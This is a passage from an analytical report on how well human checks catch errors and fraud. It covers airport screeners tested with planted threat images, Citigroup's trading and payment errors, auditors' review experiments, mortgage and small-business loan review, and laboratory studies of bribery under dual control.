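Buser and colleagues studied whether planted threat images accurately measure screeners' ability. They compared 728 screeners' results on 1.2 million planted images, collected over four years at a European airport, with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images, so a screener who scores 90% on planted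 images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

Scoring a person's checking fairly takes many planted errors. With about 100 per screener, scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was noise. A screener at this airport would see 100 planted errors in roughly 3,400 bags. At the same rate, a reviewer who handled 50 items a day would need more than three months to see 100. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a low score has consequences for a screener. Reaching 0.8 took 214 planted images on average.

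The planted images also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. Buser and colleagues cite earlier work in which screeners thought that about a third of one airport's planted images looked unrealistic. Scores at the airport Buser's team studied rose over the four years, but the team couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the stored images.

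Planting can create a new kind of complacency. When nearly every threat a screener sees is fake, the screener may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests as well. Their study can't show how much planting improves the detection of real threats, because all the screeners worked with planted images. Based on the laboratory results, planting probably helps to some extent, at least with threats that resemble the planted ones.

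### Habituation and the Citigroup trading error

Planted errors are meant for checkers who see too few real ones, and they don't help people who see too many warnings, as traders at the American bank Citigroup apparently did.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at the bank's London subsidiary meant to sell shares worth $58 million. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for the value in dollars. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

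The trader checked the order but looked at only one field, which normally showed the order's total value. The price data for that field was missing, so the system multiplied 58 million by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 visible at a time. Most were soft blocks, which traders could override, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling through the list. Hard blocks, which traders couldn't override, cancelled $248 billion of the order. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final box to confirm the remaining sale, which the box valued at about $196 billion.

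Other people could have stopped the sale but didn't. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it was busy answering clients who wanted to know why the market was falling. That desk didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software filtered out all but eight alerts about the order, and that team raised the problem 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the sale. The bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled, and it lost $48 million.

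The best evidence of habituation is a smaller incident in November 2020, described in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). A trader on the same desk closed a pop-up warning and sent an order with the wrong price limits. The trader explained that this pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits, so traders had plenty of practice at dismissing it. Earlier that year, internal auditors had found that managers in another part of the share-trading business weren't monitoring when traders overrode soft blocks.

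This doesn't prove that habituation caused the 2022 error. The trader had just seen the expected number, and the pop-up hid most of the warnings, so someone new to the system might also have clicked through. The warning about the order's total value gave no figure because of the missing price data. These facts don't explain as well why the trader accepted the final confirmation, which displayed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. Someone used to clicking through boxes might well not have read it.

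Less than two weeks later, Citigroup added a hard block that cancels any group of orders worth more than $4 billion in total. Its New York desk had used one since 2013. A hard block works even when nobody reads the warnings, but it stops only errors above its limit. An order almost 70 times larger than the trader intended would still have been below $4 billion, so stopping it could have depended on someone reading a pop-up.

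## Payment approvals and audit review: errors that passed several people

No colleague had to approve the Citigroup trader's order before it reached the market. Banks normally require a second person to approve payments, however, under a procedure called maker-checker.

### How maker-checker works

Suppose a company asks its bank to pay a supplier $4,800. Details differ between banks, but a typical payment goes through these steps:

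1. The maker enters the supplier's name and account number, the amount, the currency and the date.
2. The software checks what it can, such as whether the account number has the right number of digits, and holds the entry in a queue. No money moves yet.
3. The checker logs in separately, because the software won't let makers approve their own entries.
4. The checker compares the entry with the company's instruction, then approves it, rejects it or sends it back for correction.
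5. If the payment is large, the software may ask for another approval, usually from someone more senior.
6. The software releases the payment and records it in the bank's accounts.
7. Later that day or the next, staff reconcile the accounts, which means comparing them with a separate record that should agree with them, such as another bank's statement.

How much the fourth step catches depends on what the checker looks at. If the maker typed $48,000, a checker with the company's instruction open will see that the amounts differ, but one who reads only the entry will see a believable payment. An approval looks the same in the bank's log whether or not the checker looked at the instruction.

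Banks publish almost no figures on how many errors their checkers catch. American banks don't even have to tell regulators about near misses, in which a bank processes the wrong amount but gets the money back, according to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025). Most public evidence therefore comes from cases that became known because the check failed, and from experiments on auditors, who routinely review each other's work.

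### The Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August, it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest.

Some of the lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one. To process this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They then had to direct the principal (the amount borrowed) to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest would leave the bank. According to the law firm Cadwalader, Flexcube automatically sent payments out of the bank unless someone overrode that default.

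Overriding it required entering the wash account in three fields, as described in the software's manual. According to the trial court's opinion, the maker filled in only the "principal" field. The checker and a more senior approver both believed that this was enough, so they approved the entry. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount. It matched what they expected, because the interest was supposed to leave.

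Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money along with the interest. Staff found the mistake the next day when they reviewed the transactions. Citibank asked for the money back and recovered about $385 million, according to a summary of the case by Midpage (2022), a legal research service. Other lenders refused, and in 2021 the trial court let them keep roughly $500 million. An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2022, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022).

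Extra approvers add little when an error has a common cause, as this one did. All three people had learned the same wrong rule, so they would have approved the wrong entry every time, however carefully they checked. A fourth approver would have helped only if they had known about the other two fields.

### The $81 trillion entry

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin reconstructed what happened from an internal description of the error and from people familiar with it.

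In mid-March, a check for possible sanctions violations blocked four transactions totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a back-up screen that staff rarely used. The employee was supposed to delete the 15 zeros already in the amount field but didn't.

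A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error and approved the transaction for processing at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after the entry posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

Unlike the Revlon approvers, the second official didn't need special knowledge to see this mistake. No bank has $81 trillion, so reading the amount should have been enough. Perhaps the official skimmed the entry, or checked the account and assumed the amount was right. A long row of zeros is also hard to read, and people who rarely see a particular screen may not know what a normal entry on it looks like. More careful checking could plausibly have stopped this payment, but probably not the Revlon one.

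In both cases, the approvers examined the entry, while the people who found the error looked at its effects. To judge the Revlon entry from the screen, a checker had to understand what each field did. Someone looking at the completed transactions could see that the principal had left the bank, even if they knew nothing about the fields. Similarly, an extra $81 trillion makes an account balance wrong no matter how confusing the entry screen is.

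But reconciliation misses some errors and catches others only after the transaction. If an invoice names the wrong supplier, the bank's accounts will match the other bank's statement even though the payment should never have been made. Citigroup could reverse the $81 trillion entry because it moved between two of the bank's own ledger accounts, but by the time anyone noticed the Revlon error, the lenders had the money. Citigroup said its controls would also have stopped any of the $81 trillion from leaving the bank. That is plausible for such a large sum, but the incident didn't test it.

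### What cases of failure cannot show

When a checker notices an extra zero and sends the entry back, the error rarely makes the news, so these two cases are not evidence that payment checks rarely work.

Suppose the makers at one bank make 10,000 errors a year and the checkers catch 99% of them, so 100 get through. At another bank, the makers make 200 errors and the checkers catch half, so 100 also get through. An outsider who sees only the errors that got through can't tell which bank has the better checkers. For the same reason, we couldn't tell from the collected cases of retained surgical sponges how many sponges the counts had caught.

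Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to its internal figures, a difference small enough to be chance. Former regulators and bank risk managers told Gandel and Franklin that near misses above $1 billion were unusual at American banks. Citigroup's checkers may have been worse than other banks', or its staff may have entered more large payments by hand. We can't calculate a detection rate from these figures without also knowing how many errors of that size the checkers stopped.

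The way people discovered these errors also introduces bias. A later look at the accounts or transactions found both of them. Errors that approvers and reconciliation both miss may never become public, so these cases may make reconciliation look more reliable than it is. They show that reconciliation can find an error that several approvers missed, but not how often it does.

These cases are still useful as evidence of how checks fail. The Revlon payment shows that three people can share a false belief about a piece of software, and a bank can look for similar misunderstandings among its own staff. But the case can't show whether a bank with one approver would do better or worse than a bank with three.

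Records of caught errors, like hospital incident reports, have the opposite bias. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* explains that much of the research on mistakes in company accounts has relied on errors that auditors found and recorded.

People also don't always report the errors they notice. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, asked more than 190 auditors what they would do if they found a serious error after the formal review had ended. In an office that blamed people for mistakes, the auditors were less willing to report a colleague's error than their own. In an office that treated mistakes as something to learn from, this difference disappeared. The situation was imagined, so auditors might behave differently in practice. But if they behave similarly, some offices may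 have few recorded errors because people keep quiet about them.

### Planted errors in audit papers

Planted errors avoid these selection problems. In accounting, researchers have planted them mostly in working papers, where auditors record what they tested, how, and what they concluded. A junior auditor (the "staff auditor") usually prepares these papers, a more experienced one (the "senior") reviews them, and a manager may review them again. Reviewing takes up more than half of a manager's time, according to Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*.

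The experiments distinguish mechanical errors from conceptual ones. A mechanical error is a wrong calculation or a number miscopied from elsewhere in the file, so finding it takes little judgement. A conceptual error is a misuse of an audit procedure or a misreading of its results, such as ignoring a test result that required more work. The $81 trillion entry resembles a mechanical error. The Revlon error was closer to a conceptual one, because the amounts were right but the staff had misunderstood the procedure.

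According to Gold and colleagues, reviewers in these experiments rarely found more than half of the planted errors, even in highly simplified tasks. One of the more recent experiments, reported in *Coaching Today's Auditors*, produced a lower figure. In it, 132 senior auditors at an international accounting firm each reviewed a staff auditor's search for unrecorded liabilities, which are bills that a company owes but hasn't entered in its accounts. Nearly all the senior auditors had prepared or reviewed this kind of work before.

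The paper the seniors reviewed contained three planted errors. The staff auditor had swapped the invoice details of two items, failed to spread an expense over two accounting periods, and left out a payment large enough to require testing. On average, the seniors found 1.17 of the three errors, or 39%.

This average is well below the 66% of planted medication errors that single nurses caught in the 2026 trial, but the difference is weak evidence of who checks better. The average covers only three errors, so replacing one with a more obvious error could change it a lot. A payment checker who only has to compare an amount and an account number would probably do better than 39%, provided they actually make the comparison.

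Seniors who put more effort into coaching the staff auditor in their comments also found more errors. Explaining a mistake may make a reviewer think harder about it, but conscientious reviewers might also simply be better at both coaching and finding errors. The experiment randomly varied whether the staff auditor was likely to work on the same audit the next year. Seniors expected more benefit from coaching when the staff auditor was likely to return, but this didn't directly improve detection. They found 1.11 errors on average in that case and 1.23 otherwise, so telling reviewers to coach more wouldn't necessarily help them find errors.

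### Rank and specialism

Higher-ranking auditors are better at finding some kinds of error and worse at finding others. In a 1994 experiment by Robert Ramsay, managers found more conceptual errors than seniors, the rank below them, but seniors found more mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one rank down. Seniors were more accurate on conceptual errors, and staff auditors on mechanical ones.

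Harding and Trotman then combined the results of people who had worked separately, and found that pairing a staff auditor with a senior gave better results than pairing two seniors or two staff auditors. The mixed pairs of doctors and nurses considered earlier had only a slight advantage, and only on paper, but this experiment was designed to test whether combining people with different strengths helps. If a senior is already reviewing a file, a junior colleague may therefore be a more useful and cheaper second reviewer than another senior.

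*An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* (Bamber and Ramsay, 1997) found that reviewers who looked for only one type of error were significantly less accurate than those who looked for everything. It tested 35 managers and 39 seniors, with half of them in each group. In the first group, seniors looked only for mechanical errors and managers only for conceptual ones, a division that the professional literature had recommended and that seems sensible if the ranks have different strengths. A follow-up analysis found that this group also took longer on average.

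One possible explanation is that reviewers don't know in advance which kind of error a paper contains, so they may have to understand the whole paper to recognise either kind. The experiment shows that a sensible-looking division of checking work can make the checking worse, which is a reason for caution about the proposal by Pfeiffer and colleagues to separate mechanical comparison from critical thought in hospitals. It doesn't refute the proposal, because they would separate the two in time or place, whereas Bamber and Ramsay divided them between people.

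Reviewers also catch more errors when they know the client's industry. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, had managers and seniors review work both inside and outside the industry they specialised in. Gold and colleagues, citing the study, report that specialists caught 75% of the errors common in their own industry. The auditors weren't effective at finding errors outside their specialism. Auditors who know an industry presumably know which mistakes to expect and what its accounts usually look like. A firm that adds a reviewer from another industry may therefore catch few additional errors.

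Owhoso and colleagues also compared real teams, in which people reviewed in sequence, with nominal teams. A nominal team is a senior and a manager who each worked alone and whose results the researchers combined afterwards. If the senior finds errors A, B and C, and the manager finds C and D, their nominal team has found four errors. If two similar people work as a real team and find only three, something about working together probably made them miss one.

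This comparison separates two problems that are hard to tell apart in the nurse trial. Both members of a nominal team will tend to miss an error that is difficult for everyone, so the nominal team's score already accounts for those misses. If real teams catch even fewer errors, that suggests people check differently when they work together.

Within their specialism, real teams found fewer mechanical errors than nominal teams but did about as well on conceptual ones. Managers may have saved time by assuming that the seniors had already dealt with the arithmetic. Outside their specialism, real teams did worse on both kinds of error.

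Even so, having a reviewer can improve the original work. Gold and colleagues cite several studies in which auditors did better work when they knew someone would review it. But the early-career nurses in the 2026 trial checked less well when a colleague would check after them. The difference is likely because an audit reviewer is usually the preparer's superior and sends them comments on their mistakes. A nurse who checks a colleague's syringe usually isn't the colleague's superior and doesn't send comments back, so the first nurse has less to lose by relying on the second.

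### A field estimate, and what partners expect

Estimates from real reviews of accounts are scarce. *Examining the Examiners* (Kubic, 2021) gives one for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews companies' published accounts and sends comment letters about possible problems. In 4.6% of the reviews that led to a comment letter, SEC staff found an error that required the company to correct its accounts. Companies eventually corrected their accounts for 13.6% of the periods under review.

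Dividing the first figure by the second suggests the SEC found about a third of the errors that eventually came to light. If the 13.6% leaves out the errors the SEC found, the share is closer to a quarter. The true detection rate is probably lower still, since some errors never come to light. SEC staff were also reviewing finished accounts that the company's own auditors had already examined, so the remaining errors were probably harder than average to find.

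Without measured rates, a firm has to rely on its managers' impressions of how well people check, and those impressions tend to be too favourable. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that both staff auditors and seniors were overconfident in their own judgements about errors. In *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?* (2008), Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski asked partners, the most senior people in an audit firm, to predict which planted errors their managers and seniors would find. The partners expected their subordinates to find significantly more errors than they did. The partners' predictions were less accurate for conceptual errors than for mechanical ones, and no more accurate for important errors than for minor ones.

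## Deterrence and opposed interests: dual control against bad loans and fraud

An audit firm can test its reviewers by planting errors in a file and counting how many they find. Counting catches is a less reliable way to judge a check against fraud, because a check that deters thieves leaves the checker with little fraud to find.

### How a check can work without catching anything

Suppose that 20 employees would each steal £10,000 a year if nobody reviewed payments. The company appoints a checker who would stop half of all attempted thefts, and 19 of the 20 decide not to risk it. The last one still tries once a year. The checker catches only about one theft every two years, yet the company's losses fall from £200,000 a year to about £5,000.

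A check may catch little fraud because it deters people from stealing, or because nobody wanted to steal, in which case it wastes money. We can't tell which from the number of catches, so to measure deterrence we have to compare losses with and without the check.

Deterring a thief can take a much lower detection rate than catching most errors does. Let *p* be the chance of getting caught, *G* the gain from the theft and *L* what the thief would lose if caught, such as a job. An employee who cared only about money would stay honest when:

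- *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If a theft would bring in £10,000 and getting caught would cost £100,000, a 10% chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. But deterrence depends on how likely the employee thinks getting caught is, and someone who enters payments every day will probably notice if the checker never opens the invoices.

*An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999) tested whether a very small chance of discovery deters bribery. One player could bribe another, who played a public official. In one version, players who made a corrupt deal risked being excluded from the experiment without any pay. The chance of this was 0.3%, according to *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student paper that reused the design. The threat still reduced bribery significantly. The penalty was severe by laboratory standards,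 and people may also have overestimated so small a risk.

Deterrence can't prevent slips, because nobody decides to misread a label. At most, expecting a review can make people more careful, as it did for the auditors but apparently not for the early-career nurses.

### Opposed interests in mortgage lending

Organisations usually put checks where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to compare losses with and without a check. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) studied 76,372 mortgage applications made between February 2008 and September 2011 at a large European bank whose rules made a fair comparison possible.

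A loan officer at the bank entered each customer's income, debts and other details. Software turned these into a rating from 1 (best) to 12 and a loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). Loan officers could approve most applications alone. The riskier ones, 11% of the total, needed approval from a risk manager, who never spoke to the customer but read the documents and could question the loan officer by phone or email. In one case, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment. Nobody had budgeted for the work, and the risk manager rejected the application.

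Loan officers and risk managers had opposed interests. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent, while risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame if too many borrowers defaulted. Risk managers had also implicitly committed to accept a certain share of applications, which kept them from rejecting too many. In practice they accepted about 80%.

The bank sent its riskiest applications to risk managers, and the loans they reviewed defaulted slightly more often than the rest, at 3.18% within two years compared with 2.81%. These rates alone don't show whether the review helped, so Berg looked for loans that were alike except for the review.

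From May 2009, customers who wanted to borrow between 90% and 100% of a home's value needed a risk manager's approval if their rating was 6 or worse, but not if it was 5. Although a rating of 6 indicates more risk than a 5, 2.54% of customers rated 6 defaulted, compared with 4.36% of those rated 5. After allowing for the trend across ratings, Berg estimated that review cut the odds of default by about two thirds.

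Before May 2009, loans to those customers rated 6 hadn't needed a risk manager's approval either, so Berg could also compare such loans before and after the rule changed. Their odds of default fell by almost 60% relative to loans that the change didn't affect. The fall came when the rule changed, so a gradual improvement in the economy is unlikely to have caused it.

Loan officers could try to avoid review by adjusting the figures they entered until the rating improved. The bank's system kept the figures they first entered, and Berg used these to correct for such manipulation. With this correction, the estimated reduction in the default rate shrank only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

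Berg measured the total effect of review, which may include deterrence as well as rejection. If rejection alone halved the default rate, the fifth of applications that risk managers rejected must have included 60% of the loans that would have defaulted. That is a high detection rate for people who never met the customers. Loan officers may also have dropped doubtful applications because they expected risk managers to question them. Of the applications that needed no review, 43% ended in a loan, compared with 28% of those that needed one. Rejecting one in five would lower the 43% only to about 34%. Deterrence could explain the rest of the gap, but riskier customers may have dropped out for other reasons, so this is only weak evidence.

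Risk managers also turned away good customers. Berg's formula implies that the rejected loans would have defaulted four times as often as the accepted ones, or about 10% of the time over two years if the average was 5%, so nine out of ten rejected customers would have kept up their payments. The bank probably still gained by rejecting them. For reviewed applications, it expected to recover an average of 69% of the money after a default. At that rate, if 5% of the rejected loans had defaulted each year, the bank would have lost about 1.6% of what it had lent each year, which is more than its margin of about 1%.

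Berg attributes the improvement to the opposed incentives. Some economists argue that two people who each make the case for one side, like a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, can reach better decisions than one person who weighs both. The evidence that review reduced defaults is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Berg did show that review helped experienced loan officers as much as inexperienced ones, so the risk managers' advantage probably wasn't just greater experience. But every risk manager in the study had opposed incentives, so we can't tell how much a second loan officer, also paid by volume, would have achieved.

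### Inflated ratings in small-business lending

Brown and colleagues studied a similar conflict of interest and found much less benefit from review. Their data cover 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks gave to 3,661 small businesses between 2006 and 2013. As at Berg's bank, lending more helped the pay and careers of the loan officers but not of the credit officers who reviewed them.

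Software first calculated a score from the business's accounts and repayment history. The loan officer then answered seven questions on matters such as management quality, with options like "below average", "average" and "above average". The software combined the score and the answers into a rating from 1 to 8, which the loan officer could override by filing a report with reasons. For 77% of the ratings, a credit officer then reviewed the file and could change the result.

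Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they knew a credit officer would review them. The difference averaged about 0.2 notches, or roughly one notch for every five reviewed ratings. The loan officers may have been leaving room for the credit officer to lower the rating.

Credit officers reversed about one in eight of the ratings that loan officers had raised by a notch. They were more likely to reverse an override, which the loan officer has to justify in writing, and they hardly reacted to generous answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers seem to have known this. When they faced review, they inflated the answers more than less experienced colleagues, who relied more on overrides.

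For ratings that were reviewed, loan officers' judgement added 0.28 notches on average and credit officers took off 0.12, a net increase of 0.16. Loan officers who had the final decision added only 0.06. The final ratings were therefore slightly more generous with a second person's review than without one, although this simple comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the businesses.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether review made ratings better at predicting default, using 3,889 ratings and 161 defaults at two of the banks. When a loan officer raised a rating, the business was less likely to default than its accounts alone suggested. This was true with and without review, so the loan officers' judgement helped predict default even when they were inflating ratings. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relationship with default. Brown and colleagues concluded that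 review had not made the ratings more informative.

With so few defaults, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The evidence of inflation is also weaker than one might expect from 10,568 ratings, because it depends partly on comparing different banks. Three banks required review for at least 90% of ratings and two for almost none. At the one bank with a substantial mix of reviewed and unreviewed ratings, the inflation was about half as large, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for loan officers' experience.

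### Why the two lending studies differ

Reviewers and loan officers had opposed interests in both studies, so opposed interests alone don't guarantee a useful check. Brown and colleagues suggest that the results differed because of the kind of lending. Loan officers who deal with small businesses have more discretion, and more of what they know comes from personal contact. A risk manager can compare a mortgage applicant's stated income with an income statement, or see from an appraisal that a house is in poor condition. But when a loan officer who has met a baker rates the bakery's management "above average", the credit officer hasn't met the baker and has no document to check the rating against.

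The studies also measured different things. Berg compared the default rates of loans made with and without review, so the comparison captured any bad loan that review prevented, whether a risk manager rejected the application or a loan officer never submitted it. Brown and colleagues tested whether corrections to a rating predicted default. This test would miss the benefit if a loan officer, expecting review, never proposed a weak business. The Swiss credit officers could therefore have prevented some bad loans even though their corrections did not help predict default.

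The type of decision the reviewers made may matter too. Berg's risk managers decided whether the bank would lend, and refused about one application in five. The Swiss credit officers set a rating, which influenced the interest rate, collateral and other terms. Moving a rating by one notch prevents defaults less directly than refusing the loan.

So the two results are compatible. Review by someone with opposed interests probably helps most when the reviewer can verify the claims and refuse the request. When the reviewer depends on the proposer's word, the proposer can learn which claims will pass.

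### When two people collude

Opposed interests discourage a maker and a checker from colluding, but a bribe can give them a shared interest. Requiring two officials to agree to a corrupt deal might still seem safer than requiring one, since either can block it. If each would accept a quarter of such deals and they decided independently, only about 6% would go through.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich. One player, the client, could send an official a bribe of up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and then choose whether to do the client a favour. The favour earned the client 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. The same people played together for ten rounds.

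In some groups, two officials made these decisions together. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and they both chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they did not agree after that, the honest option applied, so either official could veto the deal.

Officials acting alone completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it.

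Similar attitudes within a pair can't explain this increase. If two officials always agreed and behaved as they would alone, they would complete only 25% of deals. Clients offered single officials 3.2 units on average and offered pairs somewhat more, 3.6 when each official received the full amount and 4.2 when the two split it. But for most bribe sizes above five units, pairs were also more likely than single officials to complete the deal.

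Schikora suggests that pairs were better at working out what would earn them more in the long run. An official gains most from a single round by keeping the bribe and doing nothing in return, but a client who has been cheated may not pay again. Two officials discussing the choice could see that returning the favour would keep the bribes coming.

This explanation makes the result less relevant to fraud that involves no client to keep happy, such as an employee stealing alone from a company's account. Schikora counts a deal as a failure whether the official refused the bribe or took it and cheated the client, so some of the single officials' better record may come from cheating clients rather than refusing bribes.

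Communication seems to be an important part of the problem. Horten compared pairs of officials who could chat for 30 seconds before each decision with pairs who couldn't. The experiment is weak evidence, since it had 177 participants, who played for snacks and drinks. The chat barely changed how often individual officials accepted bribes (50% without it and 52% with it), but it made pairs much more likely to agree, in honest as well as corrupt decisions. Both members of a pair accepted 25% of the bribes without the chat, as we would expect if they decided independently, and 41% with it.

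In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the bribe-giver's side, so that two people had to agree to offer a bribe. This made no difference when participants played only once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. According to Horten, these participants couldn't communicate. Horten also describes an experiment by Frank and colleagues in China and Germany in which groups of three could communicate and group decisions did not reduce corruption. Horten's direct comparison makes it plausible that communication explains the different results, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

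Other experiments also suggest that people find it easier to do wrong together. Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017), in *Partners in Crime*, found that people were willing to behave more antisocially when they acted in pairs. Verbel (2024), in *Easier Together*, found that in games with equivalent outcomes, people were more willing to take part in bribery, which requires someone else's agreement, than to embezzle alone.

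These games are weak evidence that banks should drop dual control. Schikora's results for pairs come from only 28 groups. Participants earned about €14 on average, the instructions avoided any mention of corruption, and nobody risked a career or a prison sentence. More importantly, the bribe reached both officials at once. A bank clerk who wants to steal has to approach a colleague first, and the colleague may report the conversation. The game removed that risk, which is a large part of why dual control deters fraud.

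In a separate paper, Schikora notes that two earlier laboratory experiments found more corruption when players could blow the whistle on each other, possibly because a client who can report an official can use that threat to make the official return the favour. Organisations nevertheless use whistle-blowing policies widely and regard them as successful, and investigators' records suggest that reports from other people uncover much fraud.

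### How organisations discover fraud

The largest collection of such records is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers 2,402 frauds, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, that employees, managers or owners committed against their own organisations. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. More than half of the tips came from employees. The typical fraud had lasted a year.

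The 13% is management review's share of discovered frauds, not the rate at which it detects fraud. It leaves out frauds that nobody noticed and those that employees never attempted because a manager would check. A manager's review could deter most thefts in an organisation and still account for few of the discoveries.

Requiring a second person's approval also gives at least one more employee a chance to notice and report fraud, though the ACFE figures don't show how many tips came from people whose approval the thief needed.

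In 49% of the cases, two or more people worked together. The median loss was $55,000 for a single fraudster, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests that people who work together can get around controls more easily, though larger schemes may also need more people. About half of the accomplices were other employees, and the rest were mostly suppliers or customers. Collusion with a supplier doesn't necessarily mean that a maker conspired with a checker.

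Dual control could prevent most frauds and still be consistent with the 49% figure. Suppose that without dual control a company would have 90 frauds by single employees and 10 by groups, and that dual control prevents 80 of the single-employee frauds and none of the group frauds. Ten of each kind remain, so half of the remaining frauds involve collusion, even though dual control prevented 80% of the total.

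Dual control also fails when one person can act as both maker and checker. A clerk who knows a colleague's password can enter a payment, log in again as the colleague and approve it, and the bank's records will show two names. The thief then needs no accomplice who might refuse or report the theft. The trader at Barings didn't need a colleague's password, because he both made and settled deals. ACFE's investigators named override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, although this covers much more than borrowed passwords. They named a lack of controls in another 33%.

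ACFE also compared frauds at organisations that had particular controls with frauds at organisations that didn't.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

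Job rotation and compulsory holidays let a second person see work that the first could otherwise hide. Rotation can also make people more candid before they hand over their work. Berg cites research by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini on loan officers, who may hesitate to report that a borrower is in trouble because doing so reflects badly on their own earlier decisions. Rotating the officers reduced this problem.

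The differences in the table are large, but the controls may not have caused them. Organisations with one control tend to have others, and each control is less common in small businesses. Only 41% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had management review, compared with 79% of larger ones. The comparison also includes only organisations where a fraud came to light. If surprise audits prevented all employee theft at some companies, those companies would be missing from the table, and the table would understate the audits' effect.

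## Design features that raised detection

Surprise audits and job rotation work partly by changing what employees expect. Other features help an honest checker find more of the existing errors. Researchers have tested several, and some made far more difference than adding a second person did in the nurse trials.

### Specific prompts

A checklist can specify which details to compare, so the checker doesn't have to remember them. White and colleagues (2010), whose experiment ISMP cites, tested this with ten chemotherapy nurses in a mock clinic. Each nurse checked seven infusion pumps with their unit's existing checklist and seven with a revised one. A colleague had programmed the pumps, and actors playing patients and staff interrupted the nurses as they checked.

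The old checklist had an instruction at the top to compare the drug label with the patient's armband, but no separate item for this check. The revised checklist added an item that listed the two details to compare, the patient's name and record number. Nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with the old checklist (3 of 20) and 80% with the revised one (16 of 20).

Ten nurses are too few to estimate the size of the improvement precisely, but a rise from 3 to 16 is very unlikely to be due to chance. A check took about two minutes with either list. The new list may have benefited from being new, since the nurses had used the old one for months. A short simulation can't show whether they would still follow the new item after a year.

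Less specific prompts did little. Both lists included a step to compare the label with the doctor's order but didn't specify which details mattered, and nurses caught only 45% of these mismatches with the old list and 60% with the new. The new list also had a large reminder to stop and consider whether the order made sense, but nurses caught none of the errors in clinical judgement with either list.

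*Elaboration and Validation of the Medication Prescription Safety Checklist* describes a pattern similar to the simulation's on two children's wards in London. After the wards introduced a checklist for prescriptions, technical errors fell from 10.8% to 7.3%, while clinical errors rose from 4.7% to 5.5%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Other things may also have changed on the wards at the same time.

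White and colleagues also tried to make the check more independent by rearranging the list so that nurses would copy the settings from the pump before they looked at the order. Nurses caught at least 80% of the programming errors with both lists, and the new sequence brought no improvement. The researchers concluded that they had only moved the bias, because a nurse who has just copied a wrong setting expects to find it on the order. This fits Pfeiffer and colleagues' objection to the idea of an independent comparison.

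A prompt helps only with errors that its designer thought of, and every added item takes time. In *Enhancing patient safety in radiotherapy*, a clinic introduced a 16-item checklist for reviewing a patient's chart before the first treatment. Four therapists said it took five to ten minutes and one said ten to fifteen. Two of the seven who were asked found the workload excessive.

### Doing the work again

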